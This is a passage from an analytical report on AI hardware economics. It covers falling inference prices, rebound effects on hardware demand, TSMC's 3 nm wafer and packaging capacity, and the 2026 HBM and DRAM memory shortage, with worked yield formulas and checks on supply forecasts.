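Gains are much larger when the model is allowed to change. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year.

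These are prices, which can fall because companies accept thinner margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that sellers briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Better chips account for only a small part of the fall, since Epoch AI (2026) finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. The remaining ninefold gain comes from some mix of smaller models, more efficient serving and lower margins.

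Other methods give much lower rates. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that quality-adjusted prices fall about 70% a year on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to most companies' models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a fall of about 40% a year from the list prices of 3,208 models, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task, and Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Roodman and Bye, estimating that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

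The methods give different results largely because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu averages over all models on sale, including ones that few careful buyers would choose. Also, six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test showed signs that newer models had seen the questions in training, which would make small models look better than they are.

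If margins stay the same and the service switches each year to a newer model of equal ability, the 88 racks would shrink in one year to about 10 at Roodman and Bye's rate, 39 at Zhang and colleagues' and 79 at Zhu's. These figures exclude the 49% that comes from better chips. A reduction to about 10 racks is plausible for a narrow job that a buyer can freely move to the cheapest adequate model. For a service with many kinds of users, a two- to threefold reduction is a safer assumption.

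### Training with less computation

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, the researchers combine many benchmarks to put models on a common scale of ability, then compare each model's score with the computation used to train it. They attribute any gains in ability that the growth in computation can't explain to better software.

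Anthropic's chief science officer goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), attributing most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of that number have typically been too high. If outsiders have also overestimated the computation behind other recent models, methods like that of Ho and colleagues understate progress in software.

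Small experiments show slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with each year's published methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year. But their runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than frontier training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help little or not at all at small scale and help more as training grows. The experiments also leave out the methods and data that laboratories don't publish.

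Progress may have sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict unseen code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. A lower value means a better model, but the measure doesn't account for how much computation each model took.

More efficient training does not directly reduce the number of racks a service needs. Training takes roughly six operations per weight in use per token of training text. If a developer gets a sixfold saving by training the same model on a sixth of the text, serving takes as much computation per token as before. If the saving comes equally from fewer weights and less text, serving applies about 2.4 times fewer weights per token. More efficient training can also free chips for serving, but a laboratory may prefer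 to use them for a better model.

### The case that hardware matters less than efficiency

These rates are a serious argument against worrying about physical limits. Better chips explain part of the 13-fold annual fall in price, leaving a fall of about ninefold. If all of that is real efficiency, and the world's computing capacity also grows 2.6-fold a year, the amount of work that AI can do at today's level of ability grows more than twentyfold a year. The number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, has been growing more slowly, at about tenfold a year.

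There was also spare computing capacity at the start. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited an estimate that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, including input. It calculated that the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's computing capacity, could generate 20 billion a second when inputs are short. Someone who planned a national tutoring service around o3-mini in early 2025 and ordered power stations for it would have found early in construction that the order was far too large. The web offers a precedent, because efficiency gains kept data centres' electricity use almost flat through most of the 2010s.

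For a fixed list of tasks, this argument is probably right. Its weakness is the assumption that the list stays fixed.

### Why cheaper tokens have raised the demand for hardware

When something gets cheaper, people use more of it, and the extra use can cancel the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect, and the case in which total consumption rises is the Jevons paradox. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor *f* and the price falls by the same factor. If use then grows by *f* to the power *e*, where *e* is the price elasticity of demand, the need for hardware changes as follows:

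New hardware need = old hardware need × *f*^(*e* − 1)

The result depends on whether *e* is above or below one. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the hardware needed falls by 37% if the elasticity is 0.8 and rises by 58% if it is 1.2.

One way AI use can grow is that new jobs become worth doing. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* gives the example of reading every scientific paper on a topic, which takes many thousands of runs of a good enough model rather than one run of the best model.

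Buyers can also spend the saving on a better model, and on OpenRouter they do so quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rival companies take four-fifths of what it loses. Zhu found that new models arrive at prices close to those of the models they surpass, and that the average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. Because few buyers stay at a fixed level of ability, most of the savings at that level do not leave machines idle.

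Total use has grown accordingly. OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion by October 2026, and its revenue grew about twelvefold a year while prices adjusted for quality fell. OpenRouter exaggerates the trend, because it attracts developers who switch readily and its revenue grew faster than that of the largest AI companies. But those companies' spending on computing is also growing, by about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI also tripled the power of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI.

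This evidence doesn't measure the elasticity, because models improved and more people learned to use them while prices fell, and some of the spending went to training and research. Some of the growth would have happened at constant prices. For example, Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes growth among the company's own researchers that is much too fast for falling prices to explain. But someone forecasting hardware needs mainly has to know whether use has grown faster than efficiency, whatever the cause, and so far it clearly has.

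### When the rebound would fail

The rebound should be weakest where an existing model already does the job and the amount of work is limited. Zhang and colleagues' figures by type of use support this. A frontier model's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but does not decline at all in translation. A translation service whose customers are satisfied can use each year's efficiency gain to run fewer machines. But programming makes up half of the classified traffic on OpenRouter, so translation has little effect on the total.

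A shortage of useful work could also limit demand for agents. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Together they could work more hours than all knowledge workers in the United States. If companies can't find enough tasks for them, or enough people to check the results, lower prices will no longer increase use much.

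Money is another limit, because spending can't triple or quadruple every year for long. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. If customers' budgets stopped growing, use would rise only as fast as prices fell (an elasticity of one). The need for hardware would then level off rather than shrink, and shortages would ease as new chips and power stations arrived.

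Hardware needs would change most if new models stopped being noticeably better than old ones. Buyers would have no reason to keep upgrading, and the steep fall in price at a fixed level of ability would translate into a fall in the hardware they need. A forecast should therefore separate work that keeps moving to the newest model from work that a small model already does well, and apply the large efficiency gains only to the second kind.

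## Checking the supply of processors

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including the processors in Nvidia's and Google's accelerators. Its newest production lines are full, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. The number of accelerators companies can buy through 2027 therefore depends mostly on factories that already exist or are nearly finished.

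### From design to rack

Designing an accelerator takes years. Google designs its TPUs for the workloads it expects two to three years later, according to Creative Strategies' *Google’s TPU Strategy Offers a Clearer View of the Next AI Bottleneck*. A company can still release chips more often than that if separate teams work on successive designs. Peddie reports in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* that Google has gone from one new TPU every two years to two in a single year.

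TSMC makes the chips on wafers, discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. Its machines lay down a film, print a pattern on it with light and etch away what isn't needed, and they repeat this for dozens of layers. Each layer is built on the one below, so extra machines let a factory, or fab, process more wafers but hardly shorten the time each wafer takes. TSMC then cuts the wafer into dies, the small rectangles that hold the circuits. Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM stacks on a shared base. Server makers mount the finished accelerators in racks and test them.

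| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Two to three years |
| Processing the wafer | Three to five months |
| Packaging and testing the accelerator | One to two months |
| Assembling and testing the rack | One to two months |
| Building a new fab, if the existing ones are full | Two to four years |

The manufacturing times are rough norms. If the design is ready and TSMC has a free slot, an order becomes a working rack in about five to nine months. Amazon's Trainium3 accelerator roughly fits this pattern. TSMC was due to start its wafers in early 2026, and *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) forecast a large rise in output in the second half of the year.

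### Why the building comes before the machines

If TSMC has no free slot, the customer has to wait for new capacity. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, says a new fab takes two to four years and some take longer. On its April 2026 earnings call, TSMC estimated two to three years, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

A single speck of dust can ruin a die, so fabs make chips in clean rooms with purer air than an operating theatre. The floor must hardly vibrate, and the machines need steady supplies of power, gases and ultrapure water. A company therefore must finish the clean room before installing the machines. Chiam and colleagues say this is why TSMC has to build more clean-room space before it can produce more wafers.

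After a fab is built, equipping it for production takes more time. In October 2026, TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona fab and was moving equipment in, but it did not expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027. These dates come from the earnings call transcribed by 张 in *台积电法说会*, in which TSMC's finance chief also said that equipment was in short supply.

TSMC can get somewhat more output from its existing clean rooms. It has postponed maintenance, moved some production steps to other fabs and converted machines from its 5 nm process to its 3 nm process. (A smaller number means a newer, denser generation of manufacturing.) Conversion adds less AI capacity than it seems to, because it takes machines away from the 5 nm family, which is used to make Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, including those in the GB200 rack. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more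 Blackwell accelerators in 2026 than Rubin accelerators, their 3 nm successors.

### How many accelerators come from a wafer

Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone makers will use 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026, and that moving 5% of them to AI would produce only about 0.1 million more Rubin accelerators. That is about five accelerators from each of the 21,850 wafers. In their larger scenario, 25% of the wafers produce 0.7 million, or 6.4 per wafer. The 0.1 million is probably 0.14 million rounded down, which would also give 6.4 per wafer.

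The number is low partly because the dies are so large. A phone processor covers roughly 100 square millimetres. Rubin has two main processor dies, each close to the largest that TSMC's machines can print in one exposure, which is 858 square millimetres. Two standard formulas show what this does to a wafer's output:

Whole dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² ÷ 4*A* − π*d* ÷ √(2*A*)

Share of dies without a defect ≈ *e*^(−*A* × *D*)

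Here *d* is the wafer's diameter, *A* is the area of a die and *D* is the number of defects per unit area. The first formula divides the wafer's area by the die's and subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The second gives the yield, the share of dies that work. The table assumes one defect per ten square centimetres, a plausible rate for a mature process, and 800 square millimetres for the large die.

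| Per wafer | Phone processor | Large AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dies | 640 | 64 |
| Yield | 90% | 45% |
| Working dies | 580 | 29 |
| Dies in each product | 1 | 2 |
| Finished products | 580 | 14 |

The AI die has eight times the area of the phone die, but a wafer yields only about one-fortieth as many products. Large dies waste more of the wafer's round edge, and a single defect ruins more silicon. Their yield also falls more when the manufacturing process is immature. At twice the defect rate, the wafer would produce about 520 phone processors but only six accelerators.

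Actual yields are higher than this formula suggests, because designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty ones. A figure of 6.4 accelerators per wafer is therefore surprisingly low. One likely reason is that the estimate also sets aside wafers for a Rubin rack's general-purpose processors and the switches that link its accelerators, since these are made on the same 3 nm production lines.

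At 6.4 per wafer, the service with a million simultaneous users would need only about 280 to 400 wafers for its 25 to 36 Rubin racks. If each user instead submitted a new document of 128,000 tokens, the service would need about 1,000 Rubin racks, or 11,000 wafers. That is about 1% of what TSMC's 3 nm lines produce in a year. (Phones account for most of the 40% or so that AI doesn't use, which puts total output at roughly 1.1 million wafers.)

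### The state of supply in late 2026

TSMC used around 70% of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025, according to CNAS. Since late 2025 it has run the lines near or above 100%. Use can exceed 100% because planned capacity leaves time for maintenance. It rose abruptly because Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main accelerators to 3 nm at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI, including supporting processors and network chips, takes just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027.

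TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in April 2026 that supply would not catch up with demand until 2027. But in October Wei told investors that the gap was still large, that customers kept raising their orders, and that it was impossible to say whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

TSMC usually stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its original target. It has made an exception for 3 nm, and in October it gave these dates:

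| New 3 nm fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

A new fab produces well below its full capacity in its first months, so even the fabs opening in 2027 will add much less to supply that year than in 2028. TSMC also expects to more than double the capacity of its newer 2 nm process in 2027, but CNAS reports that customers have already booked that capacity through 2028.

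TSMC spent $40.9 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026, LongPort reported in January. It now plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, including the $13.8 billion it spent in the third quarter. In October the company raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left the spending plan unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Sales growth is a poor measure of growth in output because it also reflects higher prices and a shift towards more expensive chips. Most of the new spending won't affect output until 2027 or 2028.

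Advanced packaging held back accelerator production in 2023, but TSMC has since expanded it considerably. Chiam and colleagues call it "tight but easing". One reason it is easing is that TSMC matches its packaging capacity to its wafer output, since packaging lines without dies would stand idle. Customers also use other suppliers. Nvidia has sent some work to the packaging company Amkor, and Google and Amazon use Intel's packaging to differing degrees.

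The easing is uneven, though. CNAS cites reports that a shortage of TSMC's packaging led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million. Packages are also getting larger, so a packaging line that handles the same total area will produce fewer of them. TSMC now makes some with five times the area its machines can print in one exposure, and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area.

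### Outbidding phone makers

AI companies could grow quickly at first because the fabs already existed and mostly served other industries. A buyer that uses 5% of a production line can double its share four times, to 80%, without anyone adding capacity. It only has to outbid the other customers, which AI companies can do. TSMC earns more from AI chips because they are large and need complex packaging, and Chiam and colleagues report that in 2026 it is clearly prioritizing them over consumer electronics.

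Some phone makers may also give up wafers because they expect to sell fewer phones. Memory has become so expensive that analysts cited by CNAS expect the smartphone market to shrink by 13% in 2026. If phone makers cut their 3 nm wafers by the same proportion, they would free about 57,000, enough for some 360,000 Rubins. The actual number is probably lower, because 3 nm chips mostly go into expensive phones. TSMC said in January that people who buy expensive phones are less sensitive to memory prices, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC also reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even when they pay less.

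Taking a larger share of 3 nm wafers can increase AI's supply only so far. Going from 60% of the wafers to 86% increases it by a factor of 1.4, and taking all the rest would increase it by a further factor of only 1.16. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Outbidding phone makers for wafers can't sustain that rate beyond 2027. Further growth will have to come from new fabs, newer processes and designs that get more computing out of each wafer.

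Turning a wafer taken from a phone maker into accelerators also requires advanced packaging, which phone processors use far less of, and HBM, which phones don't use.

### Why TSMC built cautiously

Spending on AI chips surged after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but TSMC's spending on new capacity stayed below its 2022 peak until 2025. Because a fab takes years to build, the lower spending in 2023 and 2024 explains much of the shortage in 2026.

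TSMC had good reasons to be careful. During the pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders and then couldn't regain their place in the queue when sales recovered. CNAS puts the car industry's losses in 2021 at $210 billion. Chip makers expanded in response, but customers had been over-ordering to make sure they got enough, and the manufacturers ended up with idle capacity and heavy losses. Wei has said of AI demand, "I'm also very nervous about it."

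TSMC also takes more risk than its customers. It plans to spend $165 billion on six fabs in Arizona, more than $25 billion each, and would bear most of the loss if demand disappeared. An AI company whose growth slowed could order fewer chips the following year. TSMC's 3 nm lines were only about 70% full in early 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so a few extra fabs started in 2022 might well have opened half empty.

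On the other hand, TSMC can see its customers' product plans years ahead, so it should have known that several accelerator families would move to 3 nm together. It also loses little in the short run by building too slowly, because customers have few other suppliers. Its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. In the long run a shortage helps its rivals, and Samsung has already won orders from Tesla and Nvidia. Wei said in October that TSMC did not want to leave business to others.

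TSMC's caution seems reasonable given what it knew in 2023, but less so by late 2024, when demand for accelerators had exceeded supply for two years. Since then it has looked harder for evidence of demand. In January 2026 it said it had checked repeatedly with its customers and with the cloud companies that buy from them. By October it had sent staff to inspect the construction and power supply of American data centres, and it said the results were good. If those inspections had found long delays, TSMC might have slowed its expansion, so a shortage of power can also reduce the future supply of chips.

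### What TPU shipments show

Broadcom helps Google design its TPUs and has TSMC make them. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100s, because newer and more powerful models made up more of the total. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had recently begun shipping one of these models, the TPU 8i.

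The difference is larger over a longer period. Epoch AI's earlier estimates for the last quarter of 2024 add up to about 609,000 TPUs with the computing power of 283,000 H100s. Seven quarters later, Broadcom shipped about 30% more chips, with seven times the total computing power. Some of that growth came from putting more silicon into each chip, so the number of TPUs understates the growth in wafer use as well as in computing power.

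These estimates are uncertain. For one TPU model in late 2024, Epoch AI's 90% range runs from 118,000 to 242,000 chips. A 65% rise in one quarter is also a poor guide to annual growth, because shipments of a new product often jump as production ramps up.

### Testing a supply forecast

In June 2026 a document circulated in which the Japanese bank Mizuho, citing supply-chain contacts, forecast that Google would ship more than 35 million TPUs in 2028. 龙 reports in *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星* that this was five times the number in Mizuho's own model. It was also more than twice the number of custom chips that the research firm Counterpoint expected from all the large cloud companies combined. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) gives a lower figure.

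The wafer calculation offers a quick test. Chiam and colleagues' scenarios imply about 14 TPUs per 3 nm wafer, so the forecasts for 2028 would require roughly these amounts:

| TPUs in one year | Wafers needed | Compared with all 3 nm output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million (Mizuho's model) | 0.5 million | About half |
| 15 million (TechSpot) | 1.1 million | All of it |
| 35 million (Mizuho's contacts) | 2.6 million | More than twice |

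TSMC will have more capacity by 2028, and some TPUs may use other processes, so the test doesn't rule out 15 million of them. But 35 million would require much more capacity than TSMC has scheduled, and Nvidia, Amazon and the phone makers would still have to compete for what was left.

A second test is to compare recent shipments with the same article's estimate of 4.3 million TPUs for 2026. Broadcom shipped about 485,000 in the second quarter and 800,000 in the third. If it shipped no more in the first quarter than in the second, its total by the end of September was at most 1.8 million. Reaching 4.3 million would take another 2.5 million in the last quarter, about three times the third quarter's record. Even a total of three million for the year would take 1.2 million in that quarter. Chips from Google's second design partner, MediaTek, would narrow the gap, but hardly by enough to reach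 the higher estimate.

A forecast based on orders can overstate demand. When chips are scarce, a customer may order 150 in the hope of receiving 100, or place the same order with two suppliers. An AI company's plan to rent computing power can also appear in its own announcement, in a cloud company's purchases and in a chip designer's forecast. Adding these together counts the same demand three times. Prepaid orders are better evidence, and completed shipments are better still.

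Wafers, packaging lines and HBM supply each limit how many accelerators can be made, so a sound forecast is based on the lowest of the three limits. Forecasters who count only wafers assume that packaging will keep up. The cut in Google's expected production from four million chips to three million shows how large that mistake can be.

Announced fabs also make supply look larger than it is. TSMC says it has nearly 20 under construction worldwide, but its plans for the next few years include packaging plants, which make no wafers. It is also considering a site in Texas and discussing a joint project with Elon Musk's planned Terafab, and neither has a production date. For each fab, a forecaster should ask whether the building is finished, whether the machines are installed and when volume production will start, then allow for a gradual rise in output. In May 2026, TSMC's fourth Arizona fab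 had no building, although customers had already booked all of its future output.

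## Checking the supply of memory

Accelerators can't work without HBM, and three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all of it. They make it in the same factories as the ordinary DRAM in phones, computers and servers, but a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area. Most new memory fabs won't start production until 2028. Until then, making more HBM largely means making less ordinary memory, and even if all the production for phones and PCs switched to HBM, HBM output would only about double.

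### How makers build an HBM stack

An HBM stack has up to 16 DRAM dies on top of a base die, which connects them to the processor. The maker etches thousands of holes through each die and fills them with metal so signals can pass up and down the stack. It grinds the wafer thinner than a sheet of paper, cuts out the dies and stacks them, bonding each die's connections to those of the die below.

HBM is fast because it has many parallel connections. According to Ma and Patterson, a stack of HBM3E, the generation in the GB200 rack, has 1,024 data pins and delivers up to 1,254 gigabytes a second, about 25 times as much as a standard server memory module. HBM4, the generation in Rubin, has 2,048 pins. Nvidia wants each pin to carry about 11 gigabits a second, but Chiam and colleagues report that makers struggle to reach this speed at acceptable yields. That may be why Nvidia has lowered Rubin's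 listed bandwidth from 22 terabytes a second at launch to 19.2. With eight stacks per accelerator, this reduces the speed required of each pin from 10.7 gigabits a second to 9.4.

Stacking also multiplies the effect of flaws. The maker can't take a bonded stack apart, so one faulty die or joint can waste all the good dies in the stack. If each layer works with probability *p* and faults are independent, a stack of *n* layers works with probability *p*^*n*.

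| Chance that each layer works | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% |

Memory makers keep their yields secret. They improve yields by testing dies before stacking and building in spare connections, but the stacks are getting taller, which makes good yields harder to achieve. Google and Amazon are both moving from eight-layer stacks to twelve-layer ones.

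HBM needs so much silicon because some stacks are flawed and because the vertical connections and wide interface take up space on each die that could have held data. For example, if an HBM die needs twice the area per gigabyte of ordinary DRAM and a third of the stacks are lost, HBM needs three times as many wafers per gigabyte. Chiam and colleagues put the actual ratio at about three, rising to nearly four with HBM4 and higher still with the next version.

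### Memory for a million users

A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of HBM. The table shows how much HBM the million-user service needs, and how much ordinary DRAM the same wafers could have produced if each wafer yields three to four times as much DRAM as HBM.

| | 8,000-token inputs (88 racks) | 128,000-token inputs (3,500 racks) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 1.2 petabytes | 47 petabytes |
| Ordinary DRAM forgone | 3.5 to 4.7 petabytes | 140 to 190 petabytes |
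| The same in 16-gigabyte laptops | 220,000 to 295,000 | 9 to 12 million |

Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that buyers want about 4.3 exabytes (4,300 petabytes) of HBM in 2026, out of 49 exabytes of DRAM in total. Even the long-input service would therefore use only about 1% of a year's HBM.

A forecast that counts only HBM will miss most of the memory in these racks, because their general-purpose processors also need ordinary memory. A GB200 rack has 36 of these processors with 512 gigabytes each, or 18 terabytes in all. A Rubin rack has 36 with 1,536 gigabytes each, or 55 terabytes, which is nearly three times its HBM. The 25 to 36 Rubin racks that could serve the short-input case would need 0.5 to 0.7 petabytes of HBM and 1.4 to 2 petabytes of ordinary memory.

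HBM supply provides a second check on forecasts of accelerator production. Google's TPU v7 carries 192 gigabytes of HBM, so the 35 million TPUs that Mizuho's contacts expected for 2028 would need 6.7 exabytes at that size. That is more than one and a half times the total demand for HBM in 2026, and newer TPUs carry more.

### How much HBM can take from other memory

Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM gigabytes but takes up 22% to 28% of DRAM wafer capacity, because each gigabyte needs three to four times the wafer area of other DRAM. HBM production could grow further if consumer electronics got less memory, though not by much. They calculate that a 25% cut in shipments of consumer devices would free memory equal, in gigabytes, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. The freed wafers would produce only a quarter to a third as many gigabytes of HBM, enough to raise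 the supply by 20% to 27%.

If consumers bought no devices, HBM output could rise by 80% to 107%. The amount of AI computing power sold has grown by more than that every year. Some of the freed wafers would also have to go to ordinary server memory, because AI agents run programs and search the web on general-purpose processors. According to Counterpoint figures reported in Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026), AI data centres used to have four accelerators for each general-purpose processor and now have two.

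Meanwhile, each accelerator needs more HBM. Rubin has 50% more than Blackwell, and Chiam and colleagues expected the next version, Rubin Ultra, to have about four times as much as Rubin.

DRAM makers used to increase output without new buildings by fitting more data on each die, but die capacity now grows more slowly. Ma and Patterson find that it once quadrupled every three to six years, but that quadrupling it from the 8 gigabits of 2014 will take more than ten years.

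### The shortage of 2026

DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint. Figures from its competitor TrendForce imply almost the same growth. TrendForce put the quarter's revenue at $192.6 billion, as reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). A year earlier, TrendForce (2025) gave one maker's revenue as $13.75 billion and its share as 33.2%, which puts the whole market at about $41 billion.

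Most of the 369% increase over the year came from prices. GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soared up to 50% in Q4* reports Counterpoint's forecast that DRAM production would grow 24% in 2026. If shipments grew at that rate, the average price became about 3.8 times as high. Some products rose more. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current memory standard for PCs and servers, went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. One common way of calculating the average price rise is wrong because it mixes annual and quarterly growth. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, for example, compares the 369% annual increase with a rise of about 4% in shipments over the previous quarter, which would make prices 4.5 times as high.

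Flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, gives a cleaner comparison. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports revenue up around 400% in a year and shipments up 14%, so prices were about 4.4 times as high. Economists call supply inelastic when output responds this little to price. Each doubling of the price came with only about 6% more output, and makers would probably have added some of that anyway.

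Supply is inelastic because the existing fabs are full and new ones take years. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from a Washington think tank, puts the cost of a new memory fab at $15 billion to $20 billion. When makers can't produce more, the price has to rise until enough buyers give up. If *e* is again the price elasticity of demand:

New price = old price × (amount wanted at the old price ÷ amount supplied)^(1 ÷ *e*)

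If the elasticity is 0.3, which is only an assumption, a 3.8-fold price rise implies that buyers want about 50% more memory than makers can supply. A shortage of that size can raise the price almost fourfold because the remaining buyers, many of them building data centres, hardly reduce their orders when the price goes up.

### Who goes without

TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments fell about 20%, more than analysts had forecast. Analysts had expected PC shipments to fall 11%, according to CNAS. DRAM can make up to 30% of the parts cost of a phone or laptop, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15% to 20% going into 2026, and in June Apple said it could no longer shield customers from the increases. Samsung earned a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter, but its phone and network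 equipment division lost money.

Carmakers are in a difficult position because they take a long time to approve replacement parts. Even the largest AI companies can't get all the memory they want. Meta has said it will keep some older data centres running longer because it can't buy new servers fast enough.

Long-term contracts now largely determine who gets memory and at what price. 박 reports that price ceilings in these contracts cover about half of all DRAM purchases. American cloud companies signed multi-year deals and then ordered additional server memory. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. This forecast more likely refers to the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts than to total output, since TrendForce expects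 total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter.

TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth quarter. That is a slower rise than before, partly because of the ceilings and partly because phone and PC makers can't pay much more. If prices quadrupled again, they couldn't stay that high for long, because DRAM revenue is already running at about $770 billion a year, not far below Epoch AI's estimate of the AI industry's entire capital spending.

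The price rise has also weakened the incentive to make HBM. Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, said in October that DRAM cost about $2 per gigabit and that HBM4 was heading towards $4. A wafer of HBM produces a quarter to a third as many gigabits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so at these prices it brings in half to two-thirds as much revenue. HBM also costs more to package.

HBM prices lagged because makers had agreed to them before the shortage became acute. Chiam and colleagues expect that accelerator companies will have to pay more in their 2027 contracts to get makers to devote more wafers to HBM. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that makers will use every spare wafer for HBM just because AI companies are rich.

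### Why the makers held back

Memory makers have often built too much. When prices are high, they all start new fabs, which open at about the same time a few years later. Prices then collapse for the same reason they soared. With the elasticity of 0.3, a 20% surplus cuts the price by about 45%. Makers can't easily cut production, because most of a fab's cost is in the building and machines, which they have to pay for even when the fab is idle. Their chips are also largely interchangeable, so customers can switch to the cheapest seller.

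CNAS counts more than 20 significant memory producers in the 1990s and three main ones today. In 2023 and 2024 the remaining producers sold memory at a loss again, and they cut their investment in new fabs. That lower spending now limits output, as at TSMC.

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which took 88% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, are understandably cautious about expanding, but each also earns more when none of them expands quickly. Their warnings about overbuilding, and their opposition to government measures that would affect prices or capacity, therefore deserve some scepticism.

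### Shortage until 2030, or a glut

SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said the shortage could last until 2030. Micron's Sanjay Mehrotra expects supply to remain well short of demand "for the foreseeable future". Supporters of this view argue that AI has changed the market, because agents need ordinary memory as well as HBM. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes this as one of the most significant developments of the current cycle. Long contracts also make orders harder to cancel than in earlier booms.

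*Micron's massive profits are a guarantee of trouble* (Bryant, 2026) takes the opposite view, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity. The industry's history and the memory makers' plans support them. Samsung and SK Hynix intend to spend more than $500 billion on new South Korean facilities. Buyers now care more about securing supply than about price, as they did before the last glut.

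Some of today's demand could also prove smaller than it looks. CSIS reports that OpenAI reached agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, about 40% of world output. If OpenAI takes much less than that maximum, other buyers will get the rest.

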